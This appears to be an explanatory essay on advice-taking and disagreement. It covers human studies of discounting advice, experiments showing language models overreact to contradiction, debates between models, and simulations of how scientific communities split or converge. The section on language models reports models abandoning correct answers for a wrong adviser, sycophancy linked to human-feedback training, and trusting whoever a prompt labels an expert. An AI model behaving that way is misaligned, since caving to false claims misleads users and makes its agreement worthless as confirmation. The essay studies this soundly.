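People discount advice even when they know how good it is, so missing information can't be the whole problem. The German participants in the rainfall study knew how many measurements each side had, and still gave an equally informed adviser only 44% of the weight. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) tested this more thoroughly in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*. Their 89 participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, with advice from seven artificial advisers who differed in accuracy and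 in how well their confidence matched it. In one experiment, participants learned about the advisers from feedback after each answer. In the other, the researchers also told them about each adviser's performance and their own. People still gave their own judgement and confidence too much weight, and this hurt their performance most when the adviser was good.

Anchoring fits these results better, and it can also explain why people still gave some weight to their own blind guesses. It doesn't explain why they moved 8% of the way towards an adviser's blind guess, unless any number can act as an anchor.

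A more favourable explanation is that caution is sensible outside the laboratory, where an adviser may be careless or have something to sell. Mild suspicion is enough to justify the usual weight of 37%, which is right if a typical stranger's errors are about 30% larger than yours. Such caution would also explain why people treat an adviser they know nothing about almost like a poor one. Bailey and colleagues suggest that the risk of bad advice affects people more than the chance of good advice.

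But caution can't justify everything people do in these experiments. In Yaniv and Milyavsky's study, both the participants and their advisers were students, and students can't all be more accurate than the average student. The possibility that you and your adviser relied on the same sources doesn't justify discounting the advice either. If two people are equally accurate, the best weight is 50% even when their errors are correlated, although averaging then helps less. Caution may be a good habit that people also apply in situations where it doesn't help.

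The habit of relying on one's own opinion may also have social rewards. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* presents an evolutionary model in which people who rely on their own opinions are less accurate but gain influence because others want varied opinions to learn from. That might explain why the habit survives even though it doesn't improve a person's own estimates.

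People can also give advice too much weight because the adviser sounds certain, especially when they are least able to check it. In *Own and others' confidence in social information use*, other people's confidence had the greatest effect on participants who were unsure of their own answers, although nobody had told them whether the confident people were accurate.

### How language models react to contradiction

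Attachment to an earlier answer and sensitivity to criticism are hard to tell apart in people, because researchers can't erase a person's memory of their first answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, separated the two effects in language models by hiding a model's first answer from it.

Their main experiment gave Google's Gemma 3 12B 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities, each with two possible answers. It had two steps:

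1. The model chose an answer. The researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options, adjusted to match its actual accuracy.
2. The model received the question again with a message about a second language model, including how accurate that model was, from 50% to 100%. The second model either agreed, disagreed, or had its answer blanked out. The first model then gave a final answer.

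The second model was fictional, so the researchers could attribute any response to it. They ran every combination twice, once with the first answer visible and once with it hidden.

Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when it could not. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information about the question. People show the same tendency, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias.

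Part of the gap in the first pair of figures is probably randomness, because a model may answer the same question differently the second time. GPT-4o, which the researchers also tested, changed 35.2% of its hidden answers when it received no advice, but only 0.7% of its visible ones. Randomness can't explain the rise in confidence, though, or why seeing the answer made a difference only when it was labelled as Gemma's own. When the researchers told Gemma that the answer came from another model, it changed the answer about a third of the time, whether or not the answer was visible.

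In an easier task, researchers replaced Gemma's correct first answer with a wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying.

The second effect is an overreaction to disagreement. When the first answer was hidden and the adviser disagreed, Gemma's confidence fell 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule. For example, if you are 80% sure and an adviser who is right 60% of the time disagrees, Bayes' rule would lower your confidence to 73%. A fall 2.58 times as large would take it to 61%. When the adviser agreed, Gemma's confidence rose by only about 1.1 times the correct amount.

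The same overreaction appears in when it switched. On a question with two possible answers, you should switch only if the adviser is more likely to be right than you are. Gemma switched at much higher levels of confidence:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | You should switch if your confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
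| 70% | 70% | 96% |

A model that was 75% sure of its answer usually changed it when the adviser disagreed, even though the adviser was right only 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss.

Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o showed the same two effects, with ratios of 3.40 and 2.44 for opposing advice. OpenAI's o1-preview was also more likely to keep an answer it could see, but the researchers could not measure its confidence because they had no access to its probabilities. A small DeepSeek model could not use the advice sensibly, changing its answer more often when the adviser agreed (47%) than when the adviser disagreed (34%). Developers have since replaced all these models with much stronger ones, so the exact figures may not apply to models in use in late 2026.

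### Giving way to someone who is wrong

The experiment also shows how much harm a wrong adviser can do. Gemma's first answers were right about three quarters of the time, so an adviser who always disagreed was wrong about three quarters of the time. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, it switched to the adviser's answer 85% of the time. Even if it corrected all its mistakes this way, it gave up a right answer in at least 60% of cases, so its final accuracy was at most about 40%. GPT-4o switched 84% of the time even when it could see its first answer.

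The researchers had told the models that the adviser was usually reliable, which partly explains this result. A perfect reasoner who believed that would also have got worse. But the models shifted towards the adviser's answers much more than the stated reliability justified, and a user can just as easily make a false claim of expertise.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest the cause may be training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Earlier research found that this training can increase sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Kumaran and colleagues think sycophancy is only part of the explanation, because a sycophantic model should also overreact to agreement and should yield to disagreement whether or not it can see its own answer.

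If a model gives way easily, you learn little from persuading it. Suppose it accepts 90% of your objections when it was wrong and 80% when it was right. Its agreement then has a likelihood ratio of only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, in favour of your objection. You learn more by asking the question again in a new conversation, without saying which answer you prefer.

### Contrary evidence and contrary opinions

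Models that defer to another model's unexplained answer may still resist evidence. *DERELAB* (2026) tests whether models drop a conclusion when a new fact undermines it. For instance, learning that a bird is a penguin should undo the inference that it can fly. The paper found a significant bias towards the earlier conclusion in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning.

Some models labelled the new fact correctly but didn't revise their answers accordingly. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled the fact as weakening the conclusion 95.4% of the time, but gave the right revised answer only 20.3% of the time. Extended reasoning before answering nearly removed the bias in Qwen3-32B on one type of problem, so the failure isn't inevitable in language models.

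These results seem to contradict Kumaran and colleagues' finding that models are too sensitive to opposition. The difference may be that models in their study were given another party's opposite answer, while those in *DERELAB* had to infer that a fact counted against their own. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different models and tasks. If it is right, models make the opposite mistake to people, who stick too closely to their own estimate when the only new evidence is someone else's.

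The response also depends on who disagrees. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) gave four models conflicting advice from a human and from another language model. On factual yes-or-no questions, the models changed only 4% to 7% of their answers, far fewer than in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment. When they did change an answer, they moved towards the human more than 90% of the time if the prompt called that person an expert, but less than 40% of the time if it called the person a friend. Like the people in Bailey and colleagues' data, the models responded to a description of the adviser, which can be false.

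In some settings, models come closer to the Bayesian standard. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) had models decide whether to convict a defendant as evidence arrived over three rounds. Large models' beliefs correlated moderately with the correct probabilities, but some errors remained even when the researchers told the models to follow Bayes' rule. The large models could also imitate several biased ways of updating when the prompt described them in equations. A model's response to opposition therefore depends partly on its instructions, so a single experiment can't establish how stubborn it is in general.

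### Discussion between models

If several models disagree, you can take a vote or let them discuss the question first. When two models disagree on a question with two possible answers, discussion helps only if the model with the wrong answer is more likely to switch than the one with the right answer.

Given the reactions Kumaran and colleagues measured, discussion between models would be a poor substitute for a vote. Suppose two copies of GPT-4o give different answers, and each switches 84% of the time after hearing the other's, whichever is right. If they switch independently, they will swap answers in about 70% of disputes and both keep their answers in about 3%. They will agree in the remaining 27%, but on the wrong answer as often as the right one. Someone who saw only the final answers might mistake this agreement for confirmation.

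In a real discussion, the models would also give reasons, and a good reason can favour the right answer. For example, if one model points out an arithmetic mistake, the other can check it. Models may also become too confident instead of giving way, especially if their task is to win. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates on policy questions among ten models. After each of three rounds, every debater privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. The study found debates in which both sides gave high ratings, so at least one debater was overconfident, since only one side can win. However, the ratings were predictions of who would win, and a debater can expect to win without believing its own side.

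Neither the debaters nor the models that gave way are calibrated in the way that Collina and colleagues' guarantee requires. Before letting models discuss a question, you can record each one's answer. You can then check, on questions whose answers you know, whether the discussion corrects more answers than it spoils.

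## When a group should keep its disagreements

Discussion can also harm a group whose members all reason well. Once they agree, they may stop testing the answer they rejected, and if it was the right one, nobody will find out.

### A conflict between two norms

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London and Johan Giesecke, an adviser to Sweden's public health agency, disagreed publicly about how many infected people would die and whether lockdowns would prevent many deaths in the long run. They had much the same data, mostly from China and Italy, and neither conceded.

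Cocchiaro and Trpin (2025), in *The puzzle of scientific disagreement*, argue that scientists in this position face a conflict. The usual argument for conciliation implies that each man should have become less confident, because he might have been the one who was wrong. Yet many philosophers of science think a community does better when some members stick to rival theories, because it then tests more ideas and is less likely to settle on a false one too soon.

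Cocchiaro and Trpin reject several ways of escaping the conflict. One is to appeal to the majority, since Ferguson said in April 2020 that most epidemiologists agreed with him. They reply that he was probably describing colleagues he knew, who may not have formed their opinions independently, and that a majority on his side would not excuse Giesecke anyway. They also reject the argument that the evidence left room for both opinions, because one was still less accurate than the other.

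Cocchiaro and Trpin describe what should count in choosing between the two norms, but they offer no formula. Holding out makes more sense when researchers expect new evidence, or when rival approaches might each teach the community something. Conciliating makes more sense when the evidence is already in, or when two people have used the same method on the same data and got different answers. Urgency also matters, as do people's values, such as caution or individual freedom, though these values may explain why someone holds out without making the belief any more reasonable. Cocchiaro and Trpin tentatively conclude that Ferguson and Giesecke may well have been rational to stand firm.

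These considerations conflict in Cocchiaro and Trpin's example. More data was on its way, which favours holding out, but governments had to act at once. Cocchiaro and Trpin cite research suggesting that stricter measures would have significantly reduced the human toll in Sweden. The benefits they describe also come mostly from what scientists do, such as running different studies. It's a separate question whether scientists must stay confident to do those things.

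### How sharing results can end research too early

The best-known argument for keeping disagreement alive comes from a computer model. Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, imagines medical researchers who have an old treatment and a new one that may be better or worse. In each round:

1. Each researcher tests whichever treatment they currently think is better.
2. They share the results with the colleagues they are in contact with.
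3. Everyone updates on the results they have seen, using Bayes' rule, and chooses again.

If a group already knows how well an old treatment works, testing it again teaches them nothing about a new one. If every member goes back to the old treatment, the group will get no more evidence about the new one.

Suppose the new treatment is better. Four researchers start with different credences that it is, and the two who favour it each run a trial. By chance, both trials go slightly against it. Each result had a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so each trial multiplies everyone's odds that the treatment is better by two thirds.

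| Researcher | First credence | Treatment tested | Credence after both trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | Old | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | Old | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | New | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | New | 0.46 |

All four now prefer the old treatment, so they abandon the better one for good. Nobody has made a mistake. The chance of two such unlucky trials is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If D had seen only her own result, her confidence would have dropped to 0.56 and she would have run another trial, which might have corrected the error.

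Zollman simulated larger groups, 10,000 times each, with three patterns of communication. In one, the researchers form a ring and each sees only two neighbours' results. In another, one member of the ring also communicates with everybody. In the last, everyone sees everything. The ring found the better treatment most often and the fully connected group least often, but the fully connected group was much faster when it succeeded. Zollman then tried every possible network of three to six people and found the same trade-off. In a network with few connections, a run of bad luck discourages only a few people, and the others keep testing. Good results also spread slowly, so these groups take longer.

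### Later tests of the result

Zollman reported that the order of the three networks stayed the same when he changed the model's settings. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested a wider range of settings and found that how much people communicate often doesn't affect accuracy. Zollman's new treatment worked 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. Rosenstock and colleagues tried success rates of up to 70% for the new treatment, up to 6,000 trials per round, and groups of up to 100. Limiting communication improved accuracy only when there were few researchers, few trials per round and nearly equal success rates, and otherwise it only slowed the group down.

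Suppose each researcher tests the new treatment on 1,000 patients per round. If it works 50.1% of the time, about 46% of these trials will favor the wrong treatment. If it works 55% of the time, fewer than one in 1,000 will, so there are hardly any misleading results to keep from spreading.

The benefit may still matter in practice, because scientists are more likely to have long disputes about hard questions than easy ones. But hiding results is a poor remedy when larger trials would also make misleading results rarer.

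The history of research on stomach ulcers fits the model only partly. Šešelja (2026), in *Scientific Disagreements*, describes how a large study by E. Palmer in 1954 seemed to refute the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. Researchers largely abandoned the theory until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered the bacterium responsible in the 1980s. As in Zollman's example, one influential result ended research too early, but Šešelja points out that scientists already knew Palmer's method was unreliable. Reading the study more critically might have helped as much as communicating less.

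### Mistrusting people because they disagree

In Zollman's model, the researchers fully trust each other's results, so they always end up agreeing. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) changes that one assumption by having researchers trust a colleague's evidence less when the colleague's opinion is further from their own.

Suppose Ian tests the new treatment and reports a result to Jill. If d is the distance between their credences and m is how quickly mistrust grows with distance, then

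Jill's credence that the result is real = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − her prior probability of that result)

She then averages the two credences she might adopt:

new credence = credence if the result is real × probability that it is real + credence if it isn't × probability that it isn't

This is Jeffrey's rule, a version of Bayesian updating for uncertain evidence. Under the two formulas together, Jill moves a fraction 1 − d × m of the distance she would have moved if she had trusted Ian completely. Once d × m reaches 1, she doesn't move at all.

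In an example from O'Connor and Weatherall, a new treatment works either 60% or 40% of the time. Ian starts with a credence of 0.6 that the higher rate is correct, and Jill starts with 0.3. Ian then reports seven successes in ten. The likelihood ratio is (0.6/0.4)⁴, or about 5.1, which raises Ian's credence to 0.88. It would raise Jill's to 0.68 if she fully trusted him. But if her trust falls by twice the gap between their credences (m = 2), she moves only 1 − 0.3 × 2, or 40%, of the way, and ends at 0.45. Both have moved in the right direction, but the gap between them has grown from 0.3 to 0.43, so she will move only 14% of the way next time.

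Jill may still be persuaded. If Ian's later trials each have six successes in ten, which is the average, three more will raise her credence above 0.5, and she will start testing the treatment herself. But if she had begun at 0.2, Ian's first result would have raised her credence only to 0.27. The gap between them would then be 0.61, and she stops listening to him at 0.5. Ian would probably become nearly certain, while Jill would stay at 0.27 however much evidence he collected.

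When O'Connor and Weatherall ran the model across all their settings, 50% of the groups split permanently, 40% agreed on the better treatment and 10% agreed on the worse one. They warn against taking these figures too seriously, because the results depend on the settings and a group counts as split even if only one person holds out. The more reliable finding is that greater mistrust leads to more splits and leaves more people with the false belief, even though everyone in the model is honest and can see everyone else's data.

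A group can stay split permanently only if its members completely ignore each other beyond some distance. If they always keep a little trust in each other, they eventually agree, although this can take a very long time.

O'Connor and Weatherall also model people who take evidence from a colleague whose beliefs are far from their own as a reason to believe the opposite. In that version, groups split slightly more often, and the sceptics become almost certain that the better treatment is worse.

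Jill breaks the independence principle, since her only reason for doubting Ian's data is that he disagrees with her about the question the data concern. O'Connor and Weatherall find her rule understandable, because scientists have to judge whom to trust and their own beliefs are an obvious guide, but they don't call it rational. Trusting everybody equally wouldn't always be better, though. In 1954, American tobacco companies set up a research committee that selectively shared misleading results about smoking. A community that couldn't discount such a source would be easy to manipulate.

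One proposal is to doubt sources whose data persistently differ from most other people's, rather than people whose opinions differ from your own. This is an improvement because it compares evidence with evidence. But it could still count against someone who is the first to use a better method, so a persistent difference is a reason to inspect the method before discounting the results.

### How mistrust joins unrelated disputes

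Ann discounted Beth's view of abortion partly because they disagreed about souls and rights. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, show what can happen when people discount each other's views on one subject partly because they disagree about an unrelated one. They measure the distance between two people by combining their differences on two questions, as you would measure the distance between two points on a map.

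Suppose two people have credences of 0.9 and 0.1 that vaccines are safe, and both have a credence of 0.5 that a certain crop is. The distance between them is 0.8. If m is 2, each will ignore the other's evidence about the crop, although they have never disagreed about it. Each will learn about crops only from people who share their opinion of vaccines, so the two camps can come to disagree about crops as well. In the simulations, even without a shared ideology, opinions on the two questions became more closely linked than they would have been if people had decided whom to trust separately for each question.

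This doesn't show that real political factions form this way, and Weatherall and O'Connor accept that ideology and personality may also contribute. But it does mean that opinions that usually go together may not be independent reasons to trust or distrust the people who hold them.

Slightly more people ended up with true beliefs when they discounted distant colleagues but never ignored them completely than when they trusted everyone fully. Weatherall and O'Connor think this is because slower learning kept people from settling too early, as in Zollman's sparse networks. The benefit disappeared once people stopped listening to distant colleagues altogether.

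### Working on a theory you doubt

A researcher in Zollman's model always tests whichever of the two treatments she believes is better, so the group can keep testing both only if its members keep disagreeing. But real researchers can work on a theory without believing it.

Suppose ten laboratories all have a credence of 0.8 in one theory and 0.2 in its rival. A laboratory working on the true theory has a 30% chance of making a breakthrough, independently of the others, and one working on the false theory has none. If all ten work on the favourite, the chance of at least one breakthrough is about 78%. If three switch to the rival, it rises to about 87%. The community therefore gains when the laboratories divide the work, even though they agree on how likely each theory is.

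Justin, Šešelja and colleagues, in *The Mix Matters*, tested whether separating belief from pursuit removes the conflict that Cocchiaro and Trpin describe (Trpin is an author of both papers). Their researchers choose between treatments that work 50% and 50.1% of the time, and they share all their data. In some groups, they then average their opinions about how well each treatment works. In others, they keep their own. Justin and colleagues also varied how the researchers chose what to test:

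| What researchers test | How groups that average their opinions compare |
|---|---|
| Always the treatment they think is better | Clearly worse |
| The same, but the other treatment 0.5% of the time | About as good |
| Their current treatment, until the other has looked better for ten rounds | Worse |

Averaging hurts in the first case because people who always agree also always test the same treatment, so one misleading round can lead them all to the worse treatment. A little exploration prevents this. In a group of ten, somebody tests the less popular treatment in about one round in 20, which is enough to keep the group from abandoning it permanently. Persistence also helps if it lasts long enough. When researchers waited 50 rounds before switching, groups of ten that averaged their opinions found the better treatment 93.1% of the time, compared with 95.7% for groups that didn't.

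This is good evidence that conciliation needn't damage research. Everyone can share their data and revise their beliefs, as long as somebody keeps testing the unpopular option. That seems to be a better remedy than hiding results or encouraging stubbornness.

A group can't always arrange this. Justin and colleagues note that exploring can be too expensive in experimental physics, and that it may be unethical to give patients a drug you think is much less effective. Conciliation can help with the ethical problem. A doctor who moves from 0.1 to 0.4 after hearing a colleague's opinion has a weaker objection to a trial than one who stays at 0.1.

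The simulated researchers also test every treatment equally well, whereas real people may work less hard on theories they doubt. If they do, a community might still need some true believers. The model can't settle that, but its results put the burden of proof on those who say that scientists must be overconfident for science to succeed.

### Recording dissent without forcing agreement

An institution can also separate these judgments by asking its members how likely they think each answer is, and then which answers deserve more work. If it asks only for a joint conclusion, it may lose both kinds of information.

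Cocchiaro and Trpin describe how experts evaluate proposals for Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, by scoring each one individually and then agreeing on a group score, which is often the average. Suppose four experts all give one proposal 3 out of 5, while another gets two 5s and two 1s. Both average 3, but the experts agree that the first is mediocre and disagree sharply about the second. A funder that kept the individual scores and the reasons for them could pay for a small test of the divisive proposal.

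A record of disagreement is more useful if people write down their estimates before discussing them, along with their evidence and what result would change their minds. Later readers can then see whether five dissenters relied on separate sources or the same one. An institution can also act without waiting for agreement. A government could have imposed a lockdown in 2020 while recording Ferguson's and Giesecke's estimates of the death rate, to compare with later data. Such comparisons build up a track record, which people can use to judge a dissenter whichever side of the dispute they are on themselves.

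Šešelja advises journal editors and conference organisers not to exclude people merely for belonging to a rival camp, and to encourage the camps to comment on each other's work. In 1983, a conference of Australian gastroenterologists rejected Warren and Marshall's findings about ulcers, although it accepted 56 of the 67 papers submitted. Šešelja thinks researchers must tolerate a theory only if its defenders show signs of having reasoned well, such as relevant expertise.

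*Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) shows that a wish to fit in can also divide a community permanently, and notes that different causes of lasting disagreement call for almost completely different interventions. Anonymous records should help people who are afraid to stand out, but they would do little for Jill, who has heard Ian's evidence and doesn't trust it.

To address mistrust, O'Connor and Weatherall suggest asking a neutral group to review the evidence. Their example is the dispute over whether Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection, can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Each side suspects the other of incompetence or bias. In their model, Jill, with a credence of 0.27, would ignore evidence from Ian, whose credence is 0.99, but she would move about a third of the way on evidence from a reviewer at 0.6. The reviewer has to reach her early, because a neutral reviewer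 who follows the evidence will soon agree with Ian, and Jill will then ignore the reviewer too.

A disagreement about which treatment works better should eventually end, unlike annotators' different readings of a joke. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) warns that whatever keeps a community's research varied can also delay agreement on a theory that has proved successful. An institution can guard against this by setting a date, or a number of trials, at which it will decide whether to keep funding the minority's theory. If the funding stops, it can keep a record of the minority's dissent in case new evidence gives someone a reason to resume the work.
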